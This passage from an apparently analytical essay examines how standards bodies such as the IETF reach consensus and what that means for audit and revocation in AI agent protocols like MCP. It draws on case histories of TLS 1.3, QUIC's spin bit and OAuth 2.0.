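The tie-breaker helps most when the companies have a lot at stake. An IETF chair who declares rough consensus over a remaining objection acts somewhat like this tie-breaker, as long as none of the competing designs is the chair's own. MCP's lead maintainers can end a deadlock faster than any chair, but the model assumes a neutral tie-breaker, and they work for platinum members of the foundation. Concentrated control does have one advantage in the model, because a company that knows it will set the standard has the strongest incentive to improve its own design, although its rivals then have no reason to develop theirs.

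"Quality" here means value to the participating companies, and users seldom take part. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of mobile phones, which use standardized codes to determine which carrier's network they may join. The carriers helped write those standards, and by locking the codes they could disable the phone of a customer who switched to a competitor. Companies that wrote a payment protocol might likewise rate it highly even if it left travellers unable to trace a charge.

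Real committees have other ways out of a deadlock. Negotiators who could not choose between two designs for the V.42 modem standard included both. A committee split over revocation could similarly make it optional, but then the traveller would have no assurance that the airline supports it. Some committees never finish. A group working on short-range wireless networking at the engineering body IEEE disbanded after three years because rival factions could not compromise. More meetings would probably not have helped, since in this model the length of a dispute depends on how long a side must hold out before its stubbornness is convincing.

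### Security as an externality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Suppose fast revocation checks would cost an airline $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of losses from misbehaving agents, but only $500,000 of those losses would fall on the airline. The checks would save more than they cost, but the airline would have no commercial reason to pay for them. Anderson and Moore argue that incentives are becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable.

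The problem is worse in a delegation chain, because the airline's checks do little for a traveller whose hotel agent ignores the withdrawal. Each company can reasonably wait for the others to act first. Bucknall and colleagues add a psychological obstacle, which is that people used to the price of an insecure system may refuse to pay more for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had the secure system been the only choice.

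Someone outside the exchange can change the incentives. Encrypted web connections first became common for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required them, and remained rare elsewhere for years. A committee of companies that do not bear the losses is unlikely to produce such a requirement unless an outsider can insist on it. This gives some economic support to rules such as the IETF's duty to answer every objection, although the IETF can answer an objection without imposing a requirement.

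### What early success depends on

In RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), the IETF's senior technical board compared eight cases to learn why some protocols catch on. It concluded that early success depends most on meeting a real need and being incrementally deployable, meaning that early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet does nothing. Among rivals that are similar on both counts, freely available code and specifications determine which succeeds. The board found that good design, security and an open process for maintaining the specification had little effect at first.

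Thaler and Aboba remark that many successful protocols would not pass the IETF's own review today. HTTP, the web's protocol, initially had no encryption, and its first standard version could send passwords as readable text. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly but spread because it offered some security when there was no alternative, and because each network could switch it on independently. RADIUS, which networks use to check logins, beat TACACS+, which supported encryption and had a better design in most respects.

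Multicast lets a sender transmit a video once and have routers copy it for many receivers. It did not spread between networks because every router on the path had to support it, and the owners of the routers gained less than the makers of the video applications. The Wireless Application Protocol, an early attempt to bring web pages to phones, lost to more open competitors. It had patent royalties, and companies had to pay a $27,000 entrance fee to help maintain it.

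By this account, some safety features will spread much more easily than others. A travel company can keep its own log or shorten the life of its tokens without asking anyone, and it benefits immediately. Revocation across a whole chain is more like multicast, because every party has to support it and the main beneficiary is the traveller, who deploys nothing. Companies might add logs and short-lived tokens on their own, but features like chain-wide revocation probably need a protocol requirement or outside pressure.

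Thaler and Aboba still give security some weight. They distinguish success from "wild success", in which a protocol far outgrows its intended use and becomes an attractive target. Such a protocol can survive early flaws if its designers left room for extensions, but some online games attracted players and then failed because they could not stop cheating. An open maintenance process also becomes more important at this stage, which is roughly where MCP is now. MCP's rapid growth is weak evidence of good governance or security, because on their account flaws in either would not have held it back.

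The evidence is fairly thin. Thaler and Aboba chose the cases themselves, and they call the sample "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Six of the eight cases are successes. The scoring is also sometimes loose. They credit RADIUS's victory partly to its open maintenance process from early on, but in their own assessment of the protocol they write that the process was not open at first.

### Commercial stakes and delay at the IETF

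Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012; earlier version 2010) tested whether vested interest slows agreement. His model differs slightly from the war of attrition because designs improve while the committee argues, and members can offer concessions. Some delay is therefore worthwhile, but it becomes excessive when members have a lot to gain from their own designs and must give up a lot to make concessions.

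The IETF suited Simcoe's study because it became commercial quickly. People from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups from 1993 to 2003 and studied the 2,601 that were revised at least once. For each working group, he calculated what he called the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

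Simcoe used the IETF's non-standards documents as a comparison group because commercial working groups might also take on harder technical problems than academic ones. These informational or experimental texts go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but they carry no endorsement that would give participants a reason to fight over them. If technical difficulty alone caused the delay, it should increase equally for both kinds of document as a group becomes more commercial. Any extra delay for standards is the estimated effect of commercial conflict.

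Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. The main estimate covers 773 standards and 393 other documents. It found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation widened the gap between the two by 7.8 days, so the 30-point rise over the period added nearly eight months to the gap. The estimate was 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group, and 12.3 days when he corrected for authors moving drafts from one track to the other.

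Only part of the eight-month figure comes from standards slowing down. In the main estimate, standards slowed by about 4.5 days with each point, or between four and five months in total, while non-standards documents became 3.3 days faster with each point. The rest of the figure depends on assuming that standards would otherwise have sped up in the same way. The comparison group also included some conflict. One protocol for finding names on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before it came out as an informational document.

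Two of Simcoe's other results are relevant to agent protocols. The effect was largest for applications and transport protocols, near the top of the internet's technical layers, where companies were launching new products. Agent protocols are at the top, and companies are building products on them, so standardizing them by consensus would probably be slow. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors had a gap about five months longer than those from companies. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they cannot offer a patent licence or support for someone else's standard in return. This result is less certain, because the difference fell to three months and was not statistically significant in the comparison within working groups.

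None of this shows whether the longer arguments produced better protocols. Earlier versions of the paper found that slower standards attracted more citations, but delay may improve quality, or people may just argue longer about important standards. Citations are also a poor measure of use. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, compared citations with what was known about deployment and found only a loose relationship.

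### Slower standards and the ones people use

The slowdown continued after Simcoe's data ended. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, assembled records of 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. (They count from the first draft by anyone, while Simcoe counts from the working group's first version, so their totals are not directly comparable with his.)

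The time RFCs take to publish correlates strongly with the number of drafts they go through. Document length doesn't explain why publication came to take longer, since the typical page count hardly changed. RFCs also cited more earlier work and imposed more requirements per page over time, but neither trend correlates strongly with publication time. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year rose from about one in 18 in 2000 to almost one in four by 2015. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that these discussions lead to more drafts and so to later publication.

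In a smaller study, Huitema selected 20 RFCs from 2018 at random and traced each from its first draft to publication. They took three years and four months on average, of which two years and ten months passed before the IETF-wide last call. Review by the rest of the IETF and its area directors, including the specialist security reviewers, took three to four months, and preparing the text for publication took about as long. Twenty documents are too few for precise estimates, as Huitema says, but it seems unlikely that mandatory security review makes the IETF slow. A faster body could probably adopt a similar review without losing much time.

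McQuistin and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which RFCs people deploy. Another team had already labelled 251 RFCs by hand as successful or not, and 155 of these had the detailed records that the model could use. Its best version achieved an F1 score of 0.822, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model found. RFCs tended to do better if they built on existing work and had well-defined requirements and a clear area of use.

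Companies might therefore be more likely to follow a revocation rule with a definite time limit than a vague recommendation. This is an extrapolation, because the model predicts whether people use a whole protocol, and a company can deploy a protocol while ignoring one of its rules. Clear requirements may also be a sign that engineers already understood the problem well, in which case writing vague ideas in firmer language would achieve little.

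### Who writes and who stays away

The IETF is open to anyone, but a fairly small group does much of the work. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) mapped the email and co-author networks of IETF participants and found that the top 10% sent almost 44% of the emails, although influence became somewhat less concentrated over time. It also examined how influence relates to getting a draft adopted, but a correlation there would be hard to interpret because people may become influential by writing good drafts.

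RFC authorship has become more concentrated by employer. In McQuistin and colleagues' data, the ten most common affiliations accounted for 25.6% of authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020, with Cisco alone at about 12%. Other measures suggest openness. Around 30% of each year's authors had not written an RFC before, and North America's share of authors fell from 75% to 44%, although Africa and South America each remained at about 0.5%.

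Authorship is quite concentrated for an open body, but even a prolific author needs other people to approve a draft.

The expense of participating in standards bodies keeps some people out. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium or large company that only uses technology spends $50,000 a year on each body it joins, counting staff time, travel and fees. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such bodies in 2003. A company with a patent or product at stake can justify the expense much more easily than a consumer group can, so participants will tend to be those with the strongest vested interests.

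Critics cited by Bucknall and colleagues say that "confrontational working practices" at the IETF shut out contributions from non-profit organizations. This may help explain Simcoe's finding that academic and non-profit authors wait longer. They may have little to trade, but they may also be at a disadvantage when arguing with people who have known one another for years. Newcomers do get less attention. In McQuistin and colleagues' data, nearly 55% of junior authors heard from fewer than ten senior contributors, while nearly 65% of senior authors heard from more than ten.

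A rule that objections must be answered protects only the people who participate and object. If those most likely to ask for audit records and revocation stay away because the process is too expensive or unpleasant, the rule will do less to secure these properties than its wording suggests.

### Safety as an outcome

Simcoe measured how many days consensus took, McQuistin and colleagues studied deployment, and Khare and colleagues studied influence. None of them measured how often drafts gained rules on audit or revocation, or whether objections led to those rules. Their results show how long consensus takes and who takes part, but leave open whether it makes protocols safer.

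Such a study would be feasible because the IETF keeps successive versions of its drafts and has public mailing lists. Researchers could select protocols that delegate authority and check whether the first version included a way to withdraw it. If one was added later, they could look for the review or objection that prompted it. They could do the same with MCP's proposals on GitHub. They would also need to check GitHub for IETF work, since 17 of the IETF's 122 active working groups listed a repository there in 2021 and at least one had largely abandoned its mailing list.

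The evidence so far consists of individual cases. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* credits the IETF's public process with quickly recognizing the privacy and security flaws in cookies, the small files that websites and third parties store in a browser. Recognizing such flaws is useful but does not oblige browser makers to fix them.

Delay evidently had some benefit for two of the security documents in Huitema's sample. One was TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's main encryption protocol, which took more than four years and 29 working group drafts. During that time, participants built and tested several implementations, researchers formally verified the design, and deployment tests exposed problems when the text was nearly finished.

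The other document advised against using two outdated ciphers in Kerberos, a system for logging in to networks. Its approval came 280 days after the IETF-wide last call, mostly because the area directors had to decide how to classify an older RFC and for a while nobody moved the discussion forward. About two years after the document was published, when Huitema was writing, software makers were removing the ciphers very slowly.

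## Contested protocols at the IETF

While the IETF was finishing TLS 1.3, banks and data-center operators asked the working group to keep a way for companies to read encrypted traffic on their own networks, but the group refused. Few IETF disputes have been so directly about auditability, and many of the arguments had already come up in an earlier dispute about telephones.

### Wiretapping

Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap calls, and some telephone standards bodies have written the necessary features into their standards. In 1999 an IETF working group was designing a protocol to connect the parts of a distributed phone switch, and some participants asked whether it should include such features too. The IESG thought the question was too big for one group, so it opened a public mailing list, Raven, to discuss it. ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a timeline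 of the debate, dates the list's announcement to 11 October 1999.

The IETF announcement included points on both sides. One was that if phone networks were going to have wiretaps anyway, the IETF could at least make them secure and ensure "a reliable audit capability".

Close to 500 people subscribed to the mailing list on wiretapping, and about a tenth of them posted. At a plenary meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. In a show of hands, very few people strongly supported adding wiretapping features to IETF protocols and many opposed it, but a sizable part of the audience abstained. The IETF's leaders, the IAB and IESG, then wrote the policy themselves. *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), published as RFC 2804, states that the IETF will not consider wiretapping requirements when creating and maintaining its standards.

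The IAB and IESG had mostly practical reasons. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so a body that writes standards for the whole internet is the wrong place to implement them. A wiretap has to work without alerting the sender, so the system can never guarantee privacy, and the extra complexity makes it less secure even when nobody is listening. If traffic is unencrypted, the police can often use existing network tools. The IAB and IESG saw no engineering solution for wiretapping traffic that both ends encrypt properly. They took no moral position because the IETF had no consensus on one.

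RFC 2804 defines wiretapping narrowly. The term applies only when a third party receives the information without the sender or any recipient knowing, the sender would normally expect privacy, and the third party is deliberately targeting someone. A recipient who passes on a private email is not wiretapping. By the same logic, an airline could log a travel agent's booking request and show it to an auditor. The policy therefore rules out secret access from the middle of a connection but lets the people at either end keep records.

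The IETF's policy of keeping wiretapping out of its standards also didn't stop companies from building wiretaps. The IAB and IESG wanted designs published so that others could look for flaws. In October 2004, the IETF published Cisco's architecture for lawful interception as an informational RFC, with a note explaining why such designs were not a matter for IETF standards. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy, was one of the RFC's three authors. In *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, Baker (2005) pointed network operators to the design during an argument about new wiretapping rules.

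### How TLS 1.3 ended passive decryption

Before two computers can encrypt a conversation, they need to agree on a secret key. Versions of TLS up to 1.2 let them do this with RSA key transport, in which the client generates a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, and a server may keep the same key for years.

Anyone with a copy of that private key can read a recording of the conversation, even long afterwards. Banks and other large companies used this to monitor their own data centers. They gave copies of their servers' keys to monitoring devices, which could then decrypt passing traffic without taking part in the connection, a practice called passive decryption. Anyone who steals the key can do the same with years of recorded traffic.

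TLS 1.3 uses ephemeral Diffie-Hellman instead. The client picks a random number *x* and sends *g^x*, and the server picks a random *y* and sends *g^y*. The value *g* is public, and the arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where recovering *x* from *g^x* is infeasible. Both sides can compute *g^(xy)*, but an eavesdropper who has seen only *g^x* and *g^y* cannot. Both sides then delete *x* and *y*. The server's long-term key is used only to sign the exchange and prove the server's identity, so stealing that key later doesn't help an attacker decrypt old conversations. This property is called forward secrecy, and TLS 1.2 offered it as an option.

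The working group agreed to drop RSA key transport at a meeting in March 2014. The chairs asked for objections on the mailing list by 11 April and confirmed the decision on 26 April. In *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3*, Salowey (2014) explained for the chairs that the old method lacked forward secrecy, let the client alone choose the secret and relied on RSA, which was getting weaker. Removing it would also make the protocol easier to analyse.

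### The banks' request

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS asked the working group to delay its last call. BITS was the technology policy division of a trade group representing about 100 of the top 150 US financial companies. *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (Kennedy, 2016) listed the banks' uses for decrypted traffic, including detecting fraud and malware, tracing faults and supervising employees.

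Kenny Paterson (2016), a cryptographer who had found attacks on earlier versions of TLS, answered "no". He considered the work nearly finished. The group was on its 15th draft and had removed RSA key transport about a dozen drafts earlier.

Watson Ladd, another participant, gave a fuller reply, telling the banks "don't pretend your problems are our problems". Ladd argued that they could record the same data at the endpoints, where the software already had it in readable form. They could also keep using TLS 1.2 for years, Ladd added, since browser makers hadn't even managed to get rid of SSL 3.0.

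The banks had a good answer to the first point. The law requires them to keep retrievable records of what brokers and some other employees write, and an endpoint log is much less reliable when the supervised employee controls the endpoint. Ladd asked whether the threat of being fired wasn't enough. Kennedy replied that a bank could fire an employee who evaded the controls but would still be liable for failing to create the record. The same problem arises when an AI agent can alter its own log, or when the company running the agent would prefer to lose it.

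In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016), Rich Salz answered a request to involve the companies' network staff by saying that nothing had ever stopped them from joining and that participation was "as simple as joining a mailing list". The rules did let them join, but the banks learned of the change more than two years after the group had settled it. That delay might be expected, since following a standards body takes staff time and the companies only use the technology.

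### The division over visibility

The IETF working group gave the operators 20 minutes on its agenda in November 2016. In July 2017 they brought a specific design to a meeting in Prague. Green, Droms and colleagues (2017), in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*, proposed letting a data-center server reuse *y* instead of picking a new one each time. A monitoring device with a copy of *y* could then take *g^x* from a recording and compute *g^(xy)*. The messages would look the same as before, so neither the protocol nor the client would need to change.

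*Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (Fenter, Green and colleagues, 2017) made the best case for it. Proxies that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic add cost, delay and another point of failure. Most endpoints can't capture all their traffic, and sending a separate key for each of thousands of connections a second might be too slow for live monitoring. If the IETF offered nothing, companies might refuse to adopt TLS 1.3 or hide the secrets inside ordinary-looking fields, where outsiders would struggle to detect them. A reused *y* was at least easy to spot, and a central key manager could change it more often than companies changed their RSA keys.

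They also denied that this was wiretapping under RFC 2804, because the server knew about the monitoring and enabled it. That seems consistent with the RFC's wording, since a recipient may always disclose what it receives. But it doesn't address the concern behind the policy that people would find other uses for a tool once it existed.

The IETF meeting agenda set aside 25 minutes for rebuttal. At the end, the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on visibility in data centers. The room was about evenly split, according to Housley (2017), one of the proposal's supporters. Housley wished the chairs had asked a second question about a version that required both client and server to opt in.

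*TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) set out that version in October. The client would signal its consent in its first message, and the server would send the connection's secrets in an encrypted form that the monitoring system could open. Some opponents did not want the group to discuss the subject again, but the Prague meeting had not agreed to drop it, according to a message in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018). One opponent replied in the same thread that nobody could read the long argument on the mailing list and expect rough consensus. The debate went ahead in London on 19 March 2018.

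The minutes from the IETF (2018) meeting record several objections:

- The client could agree to share its secrets but had no way of knowing who would receive them. 
- Governments might require operators to hand over the keys.
- Researchers had analysed TLS 1.3 for years but had not analysed this addition.
- A company that controls both ends of a connection can arrange monitoring privately, without a public standard.

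Opponents also objected specifically to the opt-in. Because the client's consent was visible to the network, a national firewall could block every connection that lacked it, and people behind that firewall would have to "consent" to use the web.

The operators replied that some monitoring, such as fraud detection, had to happen live, and that they were willing to add formal analysis and let clients authenticate the key manager. Kathleen Moriarty, an area director, asked whether they could restrict the design to connections between servers inside a data center. They said no, because some clients, such as payment terminals in shops, were outside it. Their answer weakened the claim that the feature could stay inside the data center.

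The chairs took another hum and found no consensus to adopt the draft. Two days later the working group learned that TLS 1.3 had been approved, and the crowd rejoiced, according to the minutes.

Under rough consensus, an even split favours the side that wants to leave the text unchanged, which by 2017 was the side against visibility. If the banks had objected in April 2014, the group would have needed consensus to remove a feature the banks relied on, and the banks might have had the easier position.

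The refusal protected confidentiality but reduced auditability, though by how much is debatable. A decrypted recording shows what two computers sent, but not who authorized it. A device that holds the connection's keys may also be able to forge messages, so its recordings are weaker evidence than records that each sender has signed. For most agent traffic, a signed log at each end would probably be more useful to an auditor. Signed logs alone don't resolve the banks' objection about untrustworthy endpoints. One remedy is to promptly send a copy of each log entry to someone who does not control the agent.

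### ETSI's variant

The operators turned to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body that was already working on protocols to give devices in the middle of a network access to encrypted traffic. In July 2017, IETF security directors had complained about one called "mcTLS", chiefly because the name suggested an IETF protocol (IETF, 2017). ETSI answered that it planned to use the name TLS only when referring to the IETF's standards.

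In October 2018 ETSI published "eTLS" (enterprise TLS). Belyavsky (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, quoted its two differences from TLS 1.3: the server uses a static Diffie-Hellman key, and its certificate contains a notice that eTLS is in use. The first is essentially the design that had divided participants at the Prague meeting. A client can detect the monitoring if its software checks for the notice, but an ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect without detecting it.

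ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) argued that without the protocol, companies might block TLS 1.3 at the edge of their networks and force people back to older, less secure versions. ETSI (2018) described the protocol as "created by industry, for industry". In *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, Farrell (2018), one of the leading opponents at the IETF, accused ETSI of feeding on "cast-off proposals" that had failed to gain consensus because they were insecure.

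The IETF objected formally, mainly to the protocol's name, and pointed to ETSI's earlier assurance. ETSI changed the name, and *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) uses "Enterprise Transport Security". The IETF could protect its trademark-like claim to the TLS name, but it couldn't stop the design. As a technical response, Gillmor proposed that TLS clients reject servers that reuse their keys.

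A company that loses an argument at the IETF can take its proposal elsewhere, and a foundation that hosts agent protocols would face the same problem if it became stricter. But the company has to give its variant its own name and persuade software makers to adopt it. An IETF draft would also oblige new protocols that use TLS to require version 1.3, which makes staying on 1.2 less attractive for anything built now.

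### Analysis before publication

One objection in London was that the visibility proposal had not gone through the analysis that TLS 1.3 had. Such analysis was fairly new at the IETF. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) gives a history of the change, based on a 2016 paper van der Merwe wrote with Paterson. It describes the old cycle as "design, release, break, patch" and the new one as "design, break, fix, release".

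Several flaws in earlier versions of TLS came back after the IETF thought it had fixed them. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found that a server's error messages could help an attacker recover a secret encrypted with RSA. TLS 1.0 added a countermeasure, but researchers revived the attack in various forms for almost two decades. TLS 1.1 knowingly left a tiny difference in how long servers took to handle bad messages, because nobody thought an attacker could use it. Two researchers exploited it in 2013, and the definitive fix for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took about 500 lines of new code.

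Warnings about security flaws tended to have little effect without a working attack. In 1995, Phillip Rogaway described a weakness in one way of chaining encrypted blocks, but TLS 1.0 still used that method in 1999. TLS 1.1 removed it in 2006, but enough software still used TLS 1.0 in 2011 for the BEAST attack to exploit the weakness and steal the cookies that keep people logged in. According to van der Merwe, the wider TLS community seemed to need a concrete attack before it would adopt a safer design.

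For TLS 1.3, the working group published drafts from April 2014 and invited researchers to attack them. In October 2014, the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk posted a simpler design, *OPTLS* (2014), to the group's mailing list. By the seventh draft, the core of the protocol drew heavily on OPTLS. The group adapted the design where it didn't suit existing certificates, and added a fresh signature to every connection so that an attacker who briefly gained access to a server's signing key could not impersonate the server for long.

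Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modeled the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, a program that checks whether any sequence of messages can violate a stated security property. They found no violations in the draft. They then added a feature that the working group was planning, which would let a server ask a client to prove its identity in the middle of a connection, and found that an attacker could impersonate the client. The group included a fix when it introduced the feature in the next draft. This is a rare case in which a review led to specific text that protects something an auditor needs, because a log that records the wrong client would mislead the auditor.

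The Internet Society hosted a workshop in February 2016 for researchers and engineers to compare results, and smaller or more specialized meetings followed. Later work showed how an attacker could replay the data that a returning client sends in its first message. The designers accepted this risk to make connections faster and added warnings. A replay could cause an agent's flight booking to go through twice, so developers would need to keep payments out of that first message or make repeated requests harmless.

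Besides goodwill, the new approach depended on tools such as Tamarin, which had improved a lot since 2008. The designers also made TLS 1.3 easier to analyse by separating key setup from key use. Researchers could now publish good papers about a draft, whereas earlier they had gained most by breaking a finished standard. Van der Merwe and Paterson took part in the process they praise, but the dated drafts and papers support their account.

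In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the "Selfie" attack, in which a computer that uses one pre-shared key as both client and server can be tricked into talking to itself. Earlier analysis had missed the attack because the proofs assumed that each party kept to one role.

The habit of seeking formal analysis has lasted. In July 2019 the group planned to hold back an extension for delegating server credentials until someone had proved that it would not weaken the existing system (IETF, 2019). In June 2026 *FATT Chance* (Sardar, 2026) discussed formal analysis of a disputed proposal for key exchange that resists quantum computers. These methods also work outside encryption. A researcher could use Tamarin or a similar tool to check whether any agent in a delegation chain can still act after the user has withdrawn its authority, provided the specification defines withdrawal precisely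 enough to model.

### From SSL to TLS and SPDY to HTTP/2

Like MCP and A2A, TLS began at a company. Netscape released SSL in 1995 to protect purchases made through its browser, and Microsoft soon produced a rival. The IETF took up the work in 1996 and published TLS 1.0 in January 1999. It differed little from SSL 3.0, but the changes, mainly to how the protocol derived keys and checked messages for tampering, made the two incompatible. Tim Dierks, who edited the standard, recalled in a 2014 blog post that some changes, and the new name, were meant to keep the IETF from appearing to rubber-stamp Netscape's protocol.

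The IETF's three years of work did not fix the weakness Rogaway had already described, but it moved control of the protocol from one company to a working group. That group later had the authority to remove RSA key transport against the wishes of some large users.

In 2009, Google announced SPDY, a protocol meant to make web pages load faster by sending many requests over one connection and compressing their repetitive headers. The IETF's HTTP group asked for proposals in 2012 and chose SPDY as the starting point for HTTP/2 that November. The IETF published HTTP/2 as RFC 7540 in May 2015, and two of its three authors had helped design SPDY.

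The group did replace the compression. The CRIME attack had shown in 2012 that an attacker who can insert guesses into a compressed request can work out a secret cookie from the request's length, since a correct guess makes the request shorter. HTTP/2 uses a new method, HPACK, that prevents an attacker from guessing a cookie one character at a time.

Google's SPDY always ran over TLS in practice, but the working group could not agree to make encryption compulsory, so HTTP/2 also permits unencrypted connections. The main browser makers then refused to support those. A few companies had imposed a security requirement that rough consensus had failed to produce, which is a point in favour of concentrated control. It worked because browser makers wanted the protection for their own users, whereas an airline that accepts bookings from AI agents may not want revocation as much.

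Poul-Henning Kamp, a developer of web server software, argued in *HTTP/2.0: The IETF Is Phoning It In* (2015) that the IETF was so worried about becoming irrelevant that it set a schedule too short for anything except SPDY. The dates in the table below give this some support, because HTTP/2 was the quickest of the three.

| Company's protocol | First release or announcement | IETF work began | Standard | Time at the IETF | Main changes |
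|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL (Netscape) | 1995 | 1996 | TLS 1.0, January 1999 | About 3 years | Key derivation, message checks, name |
| SPDY (Google) | 2009 | 2012 | HTTP/2, May 2015 | About 2½ years | Header compression, optional encryption |
| QUIC (Google) | 2013 | 2016 | RFC 9000, May 2021 | About 4½ years | TLS 1.3 in place of Google's encryption, more hidden headers, separation from the web protocol |

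### QUIC and the spin bit

QUIC replaces TCP for many web connections. Google made it public in 2013 and could test it quickly because it ran a popular browser and many popular websites. QUIC's encryption let a returning client send data without waiting for a reply. Van der Merwe recounts that this put pressure on the TLS group to make TLS 1.3 faster. The IETF formed a QUIC working group in October 2016. By the following year, Google's engineers estimated that their version carried about 7% of internet traffic.

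The IETF working group made large changes to QUIC even though Google had already deployed it. The group replaced Google's encryption with TLS 1.3, so QUIC benefited from the analysis researchers had already done on TLS. It also separated the transport protocol from the web protocol that runs on top, which became HTTP/3, and encrypted more of each packet's header. Google eventually moved its own products to the standard. A protocol can evidently be redesigned after it has users, though this was much easier for QUIC because one company controlled so many of the clients and servers.

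Encrypting QUIC's headers hid information that network operators had used for decades. With TCP, an operator can estimate the delay between the two ends by watching packets and their acknowledgements, but QUIC encrypts the acknowledgements. CENTR's *Report on IETF99* (2017) listed both the information QUIC exposes on the wire and the TLS visibility fight among the highlights of the same Prague meeting.

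Some participants proposed exposing a single bit, the spin bit. The server copies the value it last received from the client, and the client sends the opposite of the value it last received from the server. The bit therefore flips once per round trip, so if an operator sees it flip every 50 milliseconds, the round trip between client and server takes about 50 milliseconds.

Supporters wanted the bit to find out where a connection was slow. Opponents asked why browsers should reveal anything that did not help their users. A long delay might also show that someone was using a virtual private network, since the user would be further away than the visible address suggested. After more than a year of argument and a separate study of the privacy risks, the group accepted the bit in late 2018 as an optional feature.

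RFC 9000, edited by Jana Iyengar and Martin Thomson, requires software that implements the spin bit to let administrators turn it off. Even when it is left on, the software must disable it for at least one in every 16 network paths or connection identifiers, chosen at random, so that people who turn it off do not stand out. *Does It Spin?* (Kunze, Sander and Wehrle, 2023) found the bit active on only about 10% of the web domains that supported QUIC, and most of the largest cloud companies did not implement it.

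The spin bit succeeded where the visibility option failed partly because it reveals so little. Its supporters asked for one measurement rather than a general view into the traffic, so other participants could estimate what it would expose. The spin bit does not help an operator establish who did what, so it is not a full audit feature. But someone who wants audit data in an agent protocol might do better to ask for a single field, such as a shared identifier for the user's original instruction, than for access to whole conversations.

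### OAuth 2.0

OAuth is the protocol most directly relevant to revocation. It lets someone give an application limited access to an account through an access token instead of a password, and MCP uses it for authorization. A group of web developers wrote the first version in 2007. It required the application to sign each request with its own secret, which many developers found hard to get right. Work on a simpler version 2.0 moved to the IETF.

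In July 2012, after about three years as lead editor of the OAuth 2.0 specification, Eran Hammer resigned, removed his name from the document and left the working group. He explained why in a blog post, *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*. The group had divided between web developers, who wanted a small protocol they could implement easily, and large enterprise software companies, which wanted one that allowed many different uses. When they could not agree, they tended to make the matter optional or leave it to a later document. Many of the web developers eventually stopped taking part.

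Two of the changes Hammer criticized affect the safety properties. OAuth 2.0 tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If someone steals a travel agent's token and books a flight, the airline's log shows a valid token and perhaps the travel agent's name, but doesn't identify the thief. Version 2.0 also accommodated tokens that a server can check without asking the issuer, and these can keep working after the user withdraws them. The usual remedy is to make the token expire soon and have the application use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one.

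The work continued because an IETF editor works for the group. Hammer could not withdraw the text or block it, and Dick Hardt replaced him. The IETF published the result as RFC 6749 in October 2012. RFC 6749 admits that, on its own, the specification is likely to produce "a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". In 2013, a separate RFC added a way to revoke tokens.

In the group's defence, OAuth 2.0 was easy to adopt, left room for improvements, and became the normal way to grant access on the web. It was a good design by Thaler and Aboba's test for early success, and a stricter one might have lost to something worse. Hammer himself accepted that developers who understood web security well could use it safely, but he worried about other developers.

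With OAuth 2.0, formal analysis came after the standard was published. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) found four attacks. In one, an application that works with several login services mixes them up and sends an honest service's credentials to a malicious one. An agent that connects to many servers is in much the same position. After adding fixes to their model, the researchers were able to prove it secure.

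Daniel Fett then wrote the IETF's new security guidance, RFC 9700, with Torsten Lodderstedt, John Bradley and Andrey Labunets. It came out in January 2025, more than 12 years after the protocol. The guidance forbids one of the original methods, in which the application collects the user's password, and advises against another that exposes tokens in web addresses. It also recommends tying each access token to a cryptographic key held by the application. A thief cannot use such a token without the key, and a log entry is better evidence of which application made the request.

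RFC 9700 requires either this kind of binding or rotation for refresh tokens held by applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those running in a browser. With rotation, the server replaces each refresh token after one use. If a used token is sent again, the server can't tell whether it came from a thief or the real application, so it revokes the current token and the user has to log in again.

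This correction was slow and does not change existing software. The group that made these matters optional in 2012 left others to find out which options were dangerous. Designers of a young protocol such as MCP can start from the 2025 advice, an advantage that developers who adopted OAuth in its first decade did not have.

### Other cases and the limits of these

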